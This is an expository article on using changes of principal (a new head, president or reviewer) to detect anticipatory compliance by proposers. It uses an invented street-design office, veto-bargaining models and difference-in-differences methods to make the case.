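# Changes of Principal as a Test of Anticipatory Compliance

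## Why a change of principal can reveal what a low veto count hides

In many organizations, a subordinate (the proposer) drafts a decision, and a person or body with authority over it (the principal) approves or rejects it. Civil servants write rules for a minister to sign, bank staff prepare loans for a board, and AI systems, which also count as proposers here, now write code and plans for human reviewers to accept or reject. A veto is any formal rejection by the principal, including an override. When vetoes are rare, an outsider has trouble telling who is in charge, because the records can look the same whether proposers anticipate the principal's wishes or ignore them. Political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1930s. One way around it is to wait until a principal with different preferences takes over and see whether the proposals change.

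In an invented case, a city's street-design office has eight engineers and a head who must sign every plan before roadwork starts. Over three years the engineers have sent him 180 plans, and he has signed them all. The plans keep an average of 80% of the parking spaces on each street, and the head has often said he wants to protect parking. To find out whether he really decides anything, a city council member asks how many plans he has rejected, and the answer is none.

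The engineers may be happy to remove half the parking but never draft such a plan because they expect the head not to sign it. This is anticipatory compliance, which means shaping a proposal to what the principal will probably accept, before any veto or order. Or the engineers may want to keep the parking themselves, in which case the head happens to agree with them and they would draft the same plan for anybody. Or the head may be signing plans without reviewing them, and the engineers, who know this, design the streets however they like.

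Both can happen at once. A head might study the plans for main roads and sign the plans for side streets without reading them. But the council member still needs to know roughly which it is, because the remedies differ. Stricter sign-off rules are badly needed if the head isn't reading the plans, but they are pointless if the engineers already give him everything he wants.

### Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions

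The idea that people comply in advance got its standard name from Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard. In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Friedrich (1937) ranked influence next to power among the basic concepts of his field and complained that it is very hard to observe. Most influence changes what people do "without any outward appearance of change". An observer sees consent, as in the 180 signatures in the street-design office, though the relationship may involve a good deal of constraint.

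Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course, which implied that the public hardly mattered. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public or Parliament would react to a move, and because they guessed well, they seldom had to back down.

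On the same page, Friedrich discusses Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War. Grey put off making Britain's position clear because he feared that a public promise to join France and Russia against Germany would bring the cabinet down. Parliament and the public had no proposal to reject, but Friedrich still counted the delay as their influence, and "of the most fatal sort".

He drew the rule of anticipated reactions from this. Under this rule, if an observer sees a person or group force the reversal of at least one earlier decision, that person or group probably has influence throughout the setting, including over the many decisions that nobody reversed. He later devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963) to influence and the rule.

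Read literally, the rule applies only after a reversal, so it covers fewer cases than its name suggests. Crowe's Foreign Office qualifies because of the Venezuela reversal, but an office with no vetoes in 180 plans does not. Even one veto would be weak evidence that engineers are anticipating the head's objections. A head who rejected a plan in his first month and then stopped reading them would meet the rule's condition as well as one whose engineers have tried to anticipate his objections ever since.

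Friedrich also relied on knowing what the officials discussed before they acted, which outsiders usually don't know. The council member could ask the engineers about this. But Crowe was an insider, and if Friedrich is right, even he misjudged his own office. After three years, the engineers may no longer think about the head at all. Leaving the parking alone has become their usual practice, and they might sincerely say it's their professional judgment.

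### When two explanations fit the same record

The same difficulty arose in American politics, in a dispute over whether Congress had lost control of the regulatory agencies. Those who thought it had noted that Congress rarely held hearings on the agencies, gave their budgets and appointments only a cursory look, and often knew little about what they did. The economists Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that a Congress in firm control would behave in much the same way. Committees can reward obedient agencies through the budget, influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing, and have their staff monitor agencies informally. Hearings and investigations take time and resources, so Congress saves them for agencies that disobey, and the better this threat works, the less often Congress has to carry it out.

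Rare hearings therefore fit both theories, and "we must look elsewhere for evidence", as Weingast and Moran put it. This is usually called observational equivalence, which means that two different explanations predict the same visible record. If zero vetoes is equally likely whether the engineers are tailoring their plans or the head isn't paying attention, then seeing zero vetoes shouldn't change the council member's odds, even if the record grows from 180 signatures to 1,800.

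In practice the equivalence is seldom perfect, because engineers who have to guess what the head will accept should sometimes guess wrong. Suppose they misjudge him on 2% of plans and he catches every mistake. The chance of 180 plans without a veto is then 0.98^180, or under 3%, so a spotless record would suggest that the head doesn't read the plans. But if they misjudge him on only 0.5% of plans, the chance rises to about 41%, and a spotless record is much weaker evidence that he isn't reading. Engineers can get their error rate that low by leaving a safety margin or by asking the head before they draft anything. So the veto count is informative only to somebody who already knows how well the engineers predict the head's decisions, which is a large part of what the council member is trying to find out.

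Reformers at the time favored the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an agency's rule without passing a new law. Weingast and Moran argued that if agencies were already doing what their committees wanted, another veto would change very little and might make things worse. For evidence, they examined whether the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases followed the preferences of the senators overseeing it.

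### Influence as the effect of preferences

Why look at preferences? The answer comes from a long argument about what power and influence are.

The head's formal authority to reject any plan is not enough to show that he has power over the plans. People and states often fail to get their way despite having what look like the means. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), discussed how often this happens in international relations, where analysts count a country's weapons and money and then watch it lose to a much weaker one. He argued that a resource is useful only for getting particular people to do particular things. The right to reject plans is a resource of this kind, and it is useless to a head who never reads them. According to *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article, both Herbert Simon in 1953 and Robert Dahl in 1957 objected to inferring power from a potential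 that its holder might never use.

Baldwin places Simon's article, "Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power", in a line of work, continued by James March, Dahl and Jack Nagel, that treats power as a type of causation. On this view, to say that the head influences the plans is to say that something about him makes them different from what they would otherwise have been. Baldwin repeats Nagel's three reasons for the view's appeal. It is close to what people ordinarily mean by power. It is less prone to tautology, such as calling someone powerful because things went his way and then explaining that things went his way because he was powerful. It also lets researchers use the general methods for studying causes. The last reason matters most for the street-design office, because the general method is to vary the suspected cause, hold the rest as steady as possible, and see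 what changes.

That leaves open what about the head is the cause. His actions are a natural candidate. Dahl's intuitive idea in *The Concept of Power* (1957), quoted in Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of A's power as p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing when A takes some action, and p₂ is the probability that B does it when A does not take that action.

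This comparison fails in an office where engineers comply in anticipation, because the "no action" case already includes the head's influence. If the head sends a memo telling the engineers to protect parking, nothing changes, because they know what he wants and are already protecting it. The two probabilities are equal, p₁ − p₂ is zero, and a head who in effect dictates every plan is scored as powerless.

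Nagel wanted an account of power with room for Friedrich's rule. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), he defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. By this definition, the head has power over the plans if his preferences cause them to come out as they do, even if he never sends a memo, rejects a plan or says a word.

Results that match an actor's wishes do not show that he has power, because his wishes may not have caused them. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out the political theorist Brian Barry's way of making this distinction. Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you do try "decisiveness". An actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. A head whose engineers love parking as much as he does is lucky. He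 may also be powerful, but nobody can tell, because three years of agreement have given him no opposition to overcome.

If influence is the effect of preferences on outcomes, then observing it requires seeing the preferences change. The head has wanted the same thing for three years, so the council member has only one value of the cause and one of the effect. Those values fit a head with no influence, where the plans would keep 80% of the parking whatever the head wanted, but they also fit a head with strong influence. To tell which is true, she needs to see the plans made under a head with different preferences. She can't easily change what the current head wants, but the head may retire and be replaced by someone who wants something else. The replacement of one principal by another with different preferences is called principal turnover.

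The new principal must differ from the old one on the issue being studied. Baldwin insisted that any claim about power must specify who is influencing whom with respect to what. If a new head disagrees with the old one about drainage but agrees about parking, the change will not show whether the engineers anticipate their head's wishes on parking. The engineers also need some idea of what she wants, or they can't anticipate it.

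### The office gets a new head

When a principal with known and different preferences takes over, the test is whether the same proposers shift their proposals toward those preferences before the new principal has vetoed anything.

Suppose the head retires, and his successor has said publicly that she would gladly remove most of the parking to make room for bicycle lanes. She would be content to keep 40% of it. The eight engineers stay.

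If the engineers were writing plans for the old head, they will now start writing them for her. Within a few months the average plan might keep 55% of the parking instead of 80%, and she may well sign every one. The veto count would still be zero, but the share of parking kept would have fallen by 25 percentage points without any veto or order. The plans need not go all the way to 40%, because engineers who want to keep some of the parking have a reason to give up only as much as it takes to get her signature. Formal models of vetoes calculate how much that is.

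If the engineers were drafting what they believed in, and would do so for any head, the plans stay at 80%. The new head dislikes them and starts sending them back, so the office gets its first vetoes in years. The engineers may eventually give in, but the new head would then have influenced them by rejecting their plans. The earliest plans under the new head are therefore the most useful evidence, because the engineers drafted them before any were rejected.

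If the old head never read the plans, the result of the handover depends on whether the new head reads them. If she signs the stack on Fridays as he did, and the engineers expect her to, the plans stay at 80% and there are still no vetoes, even though she openly wants something else. That combination is hard to explain unless nobody is reviewing the plans. If she does read them, vetoes appear while the plans stay the same, which would also happen if the engineers had shared the old head's tastes. The handover can't distinguish between those two explanations, but the old files might. If the retired head signed a handful of plans that removed nearly all the parking, despite all his talk about it, he probably wasn't reading them.

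A shift in the plans also needs careful interpretation. The engineers might truly have wanted to keep 80% of the parking and changed course only because the new head's wishes were so plain. In that case they never had to adjust their plans for the old head, and he was lucky in Barry's sense. He also had influence in Nagel's sense, provided they would have adjusted their plans for him in the same way, but they might not have. Engineers who had ignored the old head for years may tailor their plans to a new head known for reading every page, and the council member would then be crediting the old head with influence that only his successor has. The inference back to the old head is safest when the two heads review about equally closely and differ mainly in what they want.

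## Theory: how proposals should move when the principal changes

How far the engineers should move their proposal for the new head depends on what she would sign and what happens to the street if she refuses. The standard way to calculate this comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants the largest budget he can get and knows what the voters want. He therefore proposes the largest budget that half of them will still prefer to the fallback. This can be far more than the typical voter would choose.

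Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, replace the voters with a single US president and give the proposer, Congress, a favorite policy of its own. They say the model also fits other situations, including a subordinate bringing a plan to a bureaucratic superior. They also let Congress override the president's veto, but this can be left out because the street-design office has no equivalent.

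### The best proposal the principal will accept

The model describes every possible plan for a single street by one number, the parking spaces it removes. It uses three points on this scale. The proposer's ideal point, p, is the plan the engineers like best. The principal's ideal point, v, is the plan the head likes best. The status quo, q, is what stays in force if she vetoes. Both sides judge a plan only by its distance from their own ideal point, and everybody knows all three numbers. The engineers make one proposal, which the head accepts or vetoes.

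The way to solve this is to start from the head's decision. She accepts a plan x if it is no further from v than the status quo is, that is, if |x − v| ≤ |q − v|. Her acceptance set therefore runs from q to its mirror image on the other side of v, which is 2v − q. The engineers can work this out before they draft anything, and they pick the plan in that set that lies closest to p. If they want to remove more spaces than the status quo does (p > q), there are three cases:

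- If v is at or below q, no acceptable change helps the engineers, and the status quo stays.
- If v lies between q and the halfway point (p + q)/2, they propose 2v − q.
- If v is at or above the halfway point, they propose p, their own favorite.

If p is below q, the same holds with the directions reversed.

Suppose the engineers want to remove 10 parking spaces from a street, which loses none if the head refuses, so p = 10 and q = 0. A head who wants to remove 3 accepts anything from 0 to 6, so the engineers propose 6. For a head at 4, they propose 8. A head at 5 accepts anything from 0 to 10, so the engineers propose 10, and they propose the same for every head above 5. A head below 0 wants more parking than the street has now. At −2, for example, she would sign only plans that add one to four spaces. The engineers don't want any of those, so they send her nothing.

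No veto occurs in any of these cases. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one cannot infer how much power the veto gives from how often it is used. The head at 3 has cut the engineers' plan from 10 to 6 and the head at 8 has changed nothing, but both have signed every plan they received.

But the head at 3 gains nothing by signing a plan that removes 6 spaces, because it is exactly as far from her ideal as a plan that removes none. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, take this as a sign of how little influence a veto confers by itself. It also makes the effect of a handover easy to misread. If a head at 4 replaces the head at 3, the plans move from 6 to 8. They have moved two spaces in the same direction as the head's ideal, which moved only one, so they are now 4 away from the new head's ideal, whereas the old plans were 3 away from her predecessor's. Researchers should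 therefore look at the direction of the shift, because checking whether plans had come closer to the head's ideal would lead them to conclude wrongly that the engineers were ignoring her.

A real head might not sign a plan that leaves her no better off. The closest experiments that Cameron and McCarty found use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Receivers often reject stingy offers that they should accept in theory, and proposers usually offer more than they should need to. Engineers might therefore leave a margin. If they always stop one space short of the limit, they propose 5 to the head at 3 and 7 to the head at 4, so the proposal still shifts by two spaces.

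### Ranges where nothing moves

Engineers who ignored the head would propose 10 to every head. An early shift toward a new head therefore points to anticipation, provided that nothing else changed at the same time, which statistical designs are meant to check.

The absence of a shift is much weaker evidence, and it is not evidence of autonomy. If a head at 9 replaces a head at 6, the plans stay at 10, though the engineers may have considered both heads' wishes carefully and would have dropped to 6 for a head at 3. There is also no shift if a head at −1 replaces a head at −5, yet both heads are powerful enough to keep the street at 0 when the engineers want 10. That case is easy to miss because the engineers never send a plan, so there is nothing on file to count.

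The model also complicates the invented handover in the street-design office, where the old plans removed 20% of the parking and the new head would like to remove 60%. Suppose the engineers sincerely want 20%, and a street keeps all its parking if she refuses to sign. She prefers removing 20% to removing none, so she signs. Unchanged plans and no vetoes can therefore come from a head who reads every page but has no better plan to choose, as well as from one who doesn't read what she signs.

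The head could try sending the plans back until they improve. Cameron and McCarty summarize a 2002 result by Primo which implies that this wouldn't help. In the last round, she faces the same choice between the plan and the status quo as in a single-round game, so she can't expect a better offer by waiting. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Primo found the same offers even when the rounds never end, and for almost any degree of patience on either side. A head is in a better position if she has powers beyond a veto, such as ordering a redesign or reassigning the engineers.

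These flat ranges may be very common. McCarty and Poole placed US presidents, legislators and bills on a single left–right line, using recorded votes in Congress and the positions presidents took on them. Their data covered 5,090 successful proposals from 1961 to 1986. Under the model's rule, the president's position should have constrained only 778 of these, about 15%. In the others, the legislator behind the proposal was closer to the president than the status quo was, and could propose what he or she wanted. A slightly different president should not have changed any of those proposals.

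### Power as sensitivity to preferences

Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, quantify Nagel's definition of power as the effect of preferences on outcomes. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if a player had wanted or done something different. For a small change in the head's ideal point v, her power is the derivative ∂x/∂v, the change in the outcome x divided by the change in v. With p = 10 and q = 0, her power is 0 when v is below 0, 2 when v is between 0 and 5, and 0 again when v is above 5. A head at 8 therefore has no power by this measure, but she is lucky in Barry's sense because she gets a plan fairly close to her wishes.

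Napel and Widgrén developed the measure partly in reply to an earlier index by Steunenberg and colleagues, which rated players by how close outcomes were, on average, to what they wanted. In a group of boys who vote on what to do each afternoon, that index would rate the leader's little brother, who has no vote but has tastes similar to the leader's, above the boys who do vote.

Napel and Widgrén also calculated how often a veto matters when preferences aren't known in advance. An agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters and needs four of them to accept. The status quo is 0, and everyone's ideal point is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The setter can do without the voter with the lowest ideal point, so the voter with the second-lowest is decisive. The proposal's sensitivity to her ideal point is 2 if that point is less than half the setter's, and 0 otherwise. This averages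 0.75 over all draws, compared with 0.625 for the setter, so the voters' side has slightly more power on average. But all of that power comes from the 37.5% of draws in which the sensitivity is 2. In the other 62.5%, a small change in what the decisive voter wants would not change the proposal. An observer should therefore often expect no shift after a single handover, even where the veto matters a great deal.

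The derivative describes small changes, but a change of principal is usually large. Replacing a head at 3 with a head at 8 moves the plans from 6 to 10, an average of 0.8 spaces per unit of v, although the sensitivity is 2 at the start of that interval and 0 at the end. A head at −2 blocks everything, but the sensitivity there is also zero, so her power becomes visible only if somebody very different replaces her.

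Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler reject the whole approach. They argue that power is an ability that comes from the rules of the game, much as salt is soluble whether or not anyone puts it in water, and that a player's preferences have no place in measuring it. Napel and Widgrén (2005) reply in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that what a person can achieve often depends on how others respond to what they think she wants. The rules give every head the same right to veto, but engineers who expect different vetoes from different heads will submit different plans to them.

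The same reply distinguishes between a change of preferences that other players can respond to and one that they don't anticipate, a distinction that closely fits anticipatory compliance. If the head secretly moves from 3 to 4, the engineers still send 6, and she signs it. If they had known, they would have sent 8. If she secretly moves from 4 to 3, they send 8, she vetoes it, and the street stays as it is. If they had known, they would have sent 6, and she would have signed it. In both cases, the difference between the known change and the secret one is due to anticipation alone.

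### A proposer who compromises instead

Some proposers may be less calculating and give weight to the principal's wishes out of loyalty or duty, or because the two sides settle their differences while drafting. A simple model is x = (1 − w)p + wv, where w is the weight on the principal's ideal point, v. With p = 10 and w = 0.4, the proposal is 7.2 for a principal at 3 and 9.2 for a principal at 8. The table compares this with the veto model, keeping q at 0.

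| Head's ideal point (v) | Proposal in the veto model | Proposal under weighted compromise |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | none (street stays at 0) | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 10 | 10.8 |

Under weighted compromise, the sensitivity is 0.4 everywhere, so any change in the head's preferences moves the plans. If all proposers behaved this way, finding no shift would be good evidence that w is close to zero and the principal has little influence.

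A single handover may not be enough to tell which model is right. Suppose the engineers' ideal point is 8 instead of 10. In the veto model, they propose 6 to a head at 3 and 8 to a head at 8. In the compromise model, with a weight of 0.4 on the head's ideal point, they propose 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 to the head at 3 and 4.8 + 3.2 = 8 to the head at 8. The two models give identical plans before and after the handover, so telling them apart takes a third head. A head at 5 would get 8 in the veto model and 6.8 in the compromise model, and a head at 12 would get 8 and 9.6 respectively.

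The models therefore differ in how plans change across several principals. In the veto model, plans move steeply over one range of principals, stay fixed outside it, and never go past the engineers' ideal point. In the compromise model, plans always move by the same fraction of the principal's shift, and they go past the engineers' ideal point when the principal is more extreme than the engineers.

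The status quo, q, offers another way to tell the two models apart, because it appears only in the veto model's formula, 2v − q. In the range where the head's veto constrains the engineers, lowering q by one unit raises the proposal by one, because a worse fallback makes the head more willing to accept an unattractive plan. Romer and Rosenthal saw a chance to test this prediction in Oregon, where school districts had to ask voters to approve any budget above a legal limit. The limit was based on a figure from 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so districts with a low figure in 1916 still had a low fallback decades later, in many cases zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, those districts would spend more.

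In this case, the record of vetoes can also help. A head at 3 accepts nothing above 6, so if she cares only about distance, she will veto a compromise plan of 7.2. With these numbers and the same assumption, every head below 3.75 would veto the compromise plan offered to her. A proposer who compromises by weight will therefore avoid vetoes only if these heads tolerate plans they would rather reject.

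McCarty and Poole's data on Congress look more like compromise in one respect. In the veto model, a bill's distance from the president should depend only on the status quo's distance from him when his position constrains the proposer, and only on the proposer's distance from him when it doesn't, with an abrupt switch between the two. McCarty and Poole found no such switch, because both distances mattered in both cases, and presidents got less accommodation than the model predicts. Errors in estimating presidents' positions could make an abrupt switch look gradual, although the results barely changed when McCarty and Poole shifted those estimates. Their preferred explanation is that the proposer is still strategic but may not know what the president will accept.

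### When the new principal is hard to read

That assumption is weakest just after a handover. Cameron and McCarty analyze a proposer who knows only that the principal is one of two types. Suppose the engineers think the new head is either strict, with an ideal point of 2, or lenient, with an ideal point of 8. They can propose removing 4 spaces, which both types would sign, or 10, which only the lenient type would sign. If π is the probability that she is strict, the gamble removes 10(1 − π) spaces on average, which is more than 4 if π is below 0.6. If the two possible ideal points were 3 and 4, the choice would be between a safe 6 and a risky 8, and the engineers would gamble only if π was below 0.25.

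Suppose the engineers put the chance of a strict head at 30%. They send 10, and the office has a 30% chance of getting its first veto in years. If it does, they learn that she is strict and drop to 4. Vetoes may therefore rise after a change of principal before proposals settle, even when the proposers are doing their best to anticipate. An outside observer would see the same pattern if the engineers had ignored the new head until she vetoed a plan. To tell the two cases apart, the observer needs to know roughly what the engineers could have known about her when they drafted the first plans.

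The new head could tell the engineers what she wants, but she has a reason to exaggerate. A head at 4 gets a plan of 8 if she is honest. If she can pass for a head at 3, she gets 6, which is closer to the 4 she wants. Cameron and McCarty describe a 1989 model by Matthews in which proposers in the engineers' position know this and discount what she says. At most, they learn whether she would accept their own favorite plan. A handover is therefore more informative when the proposers have better evidence about the new principal than her announcements.

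A principal can bluff with vetoes as well. In a 1997 model by McCarty, a lenient president may veto early bills in order to look strict and get better offers for the rest of the term. Congress can prevent this by making generous offers at the start, but its offers become less generous as the term nears its end and a reputation is worth less. Early proposals therefore move further toward the new principal than later ones. The evidence for this honeymoon effect is mixed. McCarty found that support for presidents' positions in Congress declined over time under divided government but not under unified government, as his model predicts. McCarty and Poole found that proposals became less accommodating with each month in office, but only in the range where the president's position constrained them. A researcher who relies on the first proposals after a handover should therefore check whether the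 shift lasts.

Vetoes can continue at a steady rate even when proposers understand the principal perfectly, because the principal may use them to keep advice honest. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an adviser who knows which of two policies suits the circumstances but always prefers the more aggressive one. The policymaker can get honest advice by committing in advance to always approve the mild policy when proposed and to reject the aggressive one half the time, so that the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

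### When accepted proposals become the new status quo

Romer and Rosenthal's original model covers a single vote. In many organizations, though, a proposal the principal accepts today stays in force if she vetoes the next one, which can hide the effect of a handover.

Suppose the head at 3 has accepted a plan of 6 for the whole city, so that q is now 6. The engineers still want 10, but he won't accept anything above 6. Then a head at 4 takes over. If q were still 0, the engineers would have proposed 8 to her. With q at 6, she accepts only plans between 2 and 6, and the engineers don't want to go lower, so the policy stays at 6. It changes only if the new head is above 6. The engineers propose 8 to a head at 7, and 10 to a head at 8 or above.

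The order of the principals now matters too. If a head at 8 follows a head at 3, the policy goes from 6 to 10. If the head at 8 comes first, she accepts 10, which is the engineers' favorite, and her successor at 3 inherits it. The successor would prefer 3, but a veto only lets her reject proposals, and the engineers have no reason to send any, so the policy stays at 10. This assumes that nobody looks ahead and that the principal cannot propose changes herself.

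With many voters instead of a single principal, the proposer may do better still. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a legislature in which an agenda setter makes a series of proposals, each against the status quo left by the last vote. When policy has enough dimensions, she gets her favorite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters see what she is doing. Replacing some of the voters would then not change the outcome.

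The problem mostly doesn't arise in the street-design office, because each plan concerns a different street with its own existing parking. A budget or regulation that carries over from year to year is harder to interpret. In those cases, a shift is easiest to detect in proposals on new matters, where no earlier principal's decision has set the status quo.

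## Inference: separating anticipation from other reasons that proposals change

In the veto model, only the head's ideal point changes, but at a real handover other things usually change too. The new head of the street-design office may hire her own engineers, the mayor who appointed her may have cut the roads budget, and this year's streets may be wider than last year's. Each of these could change the plans even if no engineer considered what she would sign.

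The researcher wants to know how much the new head's preferences changed the plans. This effect is the difference between the plans the engineers submit to her and the plans they would have submitted, for the same streets and with the same orders and budget, to a head who wanted what the old one wanted. The second set of plans does not exist, so the researcher has to estimate it from real plans.

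### Other reasons the plans might change

Suppose the new head replaces four of the eight engineers with people who have always liked bicycle lanes. The four who stay still keep 80% of the parking in their plans, the newcomers keep 40%, and the office average falls to 60%. Nobody has changed a plan to please the new head, but the lower average looks like anticipatory compliance. In *The Tenure of Political Appointees*, Chang, Lewis and McCarty (2001) built a model of US presidential appointees in which policy changes only when people are replaced. The president and Congress can see exactly which policies an appointee favors, and they decide whether to keep her based on what they expect her to do next. The appointee gains nothing by pretending, so she pursues her own favorite policy until she leaves or is removed.

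The remedy is to compare the same engineer's plans under both heads (a within-proposer comparison). In this example, that comparison would show no change.

The mix of streets can mislead in the same way as the mix of engineers. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) gives the example of a study that used household surveys from 1996 to 2002 to measure how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger and richer than those who came online later. Average music spending among internet users could therefore have fallen even without Napster, because the later users were less willing to pay for records. A researcher studying the street-design office should likewise compare wide streets with other wide streets, because a bicycle lane takes away less parking there than on narrow ones.

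An outside event can also both bring in a new head and change the engineers' own views. For example, a cyclist's death in a collision with a driver may make street safety the main issue in a city election. The winner appoints a head who wants bicycle lanes, but the death has also changed the engineers' minds, and they would have drafted the new plans for the old head too. This problem arises in studies of Congress whenever the same election changes both a committee's chair and the president. A researcher can compare the office with a similar one that went through the same event but kept its head, or study handovers that had nothing to do with public opinion.

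The new head may also give orders. If she sends a memo on her first day telling the engineers to remove half the parking, and they do, they have obeyed an order rather than anticipated one. The researcher needs the memos as well as the plans, and should look at plans drafted before the first memo. Looking only at topics on which she never sent a memo is riskier. She has no reason to send one where the engineers have already adjusted, so those topics will make the engineers look more compliant than they are.

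Budgets are harder to deal with than memos. If the new head cuts the money for parking meters, the engineers may drop metered spaces simply to save on maintenance. Comparing the office with others that have equally small budgets doesn't solve this, because an office that has always been poor is a bad guide to what this one would have done with its old budget. Statisticians call a variable like this a "bad control", because the change under study has itself altered it. The usual advice is to leave such variables out, but Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) show in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* that this can also mislead, since offices with different budgets may have been on different trends anyway. Under some conditions, it is enough to control for the budget before the handover. But the result is then the new head's total effect, including the effect of her budget cut,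 so isolating anticipation still requires plans from before the cut.

Old cases can hide a real shift. When the new head arrives, the engineers still have unfinished plans that they began for her predecessor. If these make up half the plans in her first three months and keep 80% of the parking, while the new ones keep 55%, the average is 67.5%, and the shift looks half as large as it is. Researchers can avoid this by dating each plan from when the engineers started it. With the successive drafts, they could also check whether the engineers reworked the old plans before sending them to her.

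Finally, outsiders often see only the proposals that the principal approved. Suppose the engineers draft ten plans every quarter, and six of them keep most of the parking. The old head signed all ten. The new head rejects three of those six, and the city publishes the seven plans she signs. The share of published plans that keep most of the parking falls from 60% to 43%, even though the engineers draft the same mix of plans as before.

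The best remedy is to obtain the rejected plans. If that isn't possible, it helps to know how many there were. If three of ten plans are unseen, the true share that kept most of the parking is between 30%, if none of the three did, and 60%, if all of them did. Shin (2024), in *Difference-in-differences Design with Outcomes Missing Not at Random*, works out similar limits for before-and-after studies with missing results, and warns that dropping the missing cases can bias the answer.

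### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A plain before-and-after comparison is valid only if the plans would otherwise have stayed the same. An interrupted time series relaxes this assumption by allowing for a trend. If the share of parking kept had been falling by one point a quarter and stood at 76% in the old head's last quarter, the researcher projects 75% for the next one. If the plans then keep only 68%, the estimated effect is −7 points. The method needs records from well before the handover, and it can't separate the effect of the new head from the effect of anything else that happened in the same quarter.

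Difference-in-differences handles some of those other events by adding a comparison group. The researcher takes the change in the office that got a new head and subtracts the change in an office that didn't. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1840s and calls it the most popular research design of its kind. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two offices would have changed by the same amount, on average, if neither had got a new head. They don't need to start at the same level. Researchers usually check whether the offices moved together in earlier years, but that can't prove they would have kept doing so.

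Another approach is to choose handovers whose timing was unrelated to the outcome. Jones and Olken (2005) did this in *Do Leaders Matter?*, which studied whether national leaders affect economic growth. Of the 105 leaders in their data who died in office after 1945, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because the unrest behind an assassination may also affect the economy. Of the rest, 57 died of natural causes or in accidents, in countries with enough data and no other recent death in office. For each of these, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, and tested whether the changes were larger than usual.

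They were larger. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The effect came from autocrats, and the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual around those dates.

This is good evidence that some leaders matter, but it isn't a test of anticipatory compliance, because growth reflects everything a leader does, including orders and appointments. Jones and Olken also tested the size of the changes but not their direction, because they had no measure of what each leader wanted. Average growth barely changed, since it rose after some deaths and fell after others.

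Their method can also miss a leader's influence when the successor is similar. We can infer little about any one death from a result for all 57 together. Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth in *Leader Value Added* and found that few were statistically significant.

A sudden death is also useful because the proposers don't expect it, though a long illness gives them time to prepare. With term limits, no recent event caused the departure, because the law fixed its date years before, but everyone has had years to prepare. Voters also still choose the successor, so public opinion may move both the successor and the proposers in the same direction.

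Close elections help with that problem. A researcher can compare cities where a candidate who favored bicycle lanes won by a percentage point with cities where one lost by a point. Opinion should be about the same in both groups, so a general change in attitudes to cycling would show up in both. But a mayor who wins by one vote can still replace the engineers and send memos, and so can the successor of someone who died. These designs help rule out the causes of a handover as an explanation for changed proposals, but they do little to rule out what the new principal does next. Assigning reviewers at random, which is practical when AI systems write the proposals, has the same limit unless the reviewers have no powers beyond reviewing.

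Placebo outcomes, the parts of the proposals on which the old and new principals agree, provide a check on all of these designs. Suppose both heads want a wheelchair ramp at every corner. Engineers adjusting to the new head's preferences should change the parking and leave the ramps alone. If the ramps change too, something else is probably affecting the proposals, such as new staff or a smaller budget. Unchanged ramps make such causes less likely, but they can't rule out an event that affected only parking.

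### When proposals change before the handover

Now suppose the mayor names the new head in March and she starts in September. Streets take months to design, so the engineers begin drafting for her in April. Their drafts keep 70% of the parking on average by August, and 55% by December. A researcher who compares December with August finds a drop of 15 points, but the full drop from the original 80% is 25 points.

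Baker and colleagues repeat the usual advice to date the change from the announcement if people react to the announcement. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, go further and treat the decision and its implementation as two separate events, each with its own effects. In one of their examples, insurers in Pennsylvania appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's plan to expand Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

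This distinction is especially useful when the principal changes. Between March and September, the new head can't veto a plan or give an order, so a shift in the drafts then is hard to attribute to anything she did in office. The shift may appear only in the drafts, because the old head still has to sign whatever the engineers submit before September.

Early changes can also go the other way. Engineers who like parking might rush through plans that keep it while the old head can still sign them, which would raise the share of parking kept over the summer. Comparing December with August would then exaggerate the drop. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, mention a similar case in which landowners killed endangered species on their land before a law could stop them from building there.

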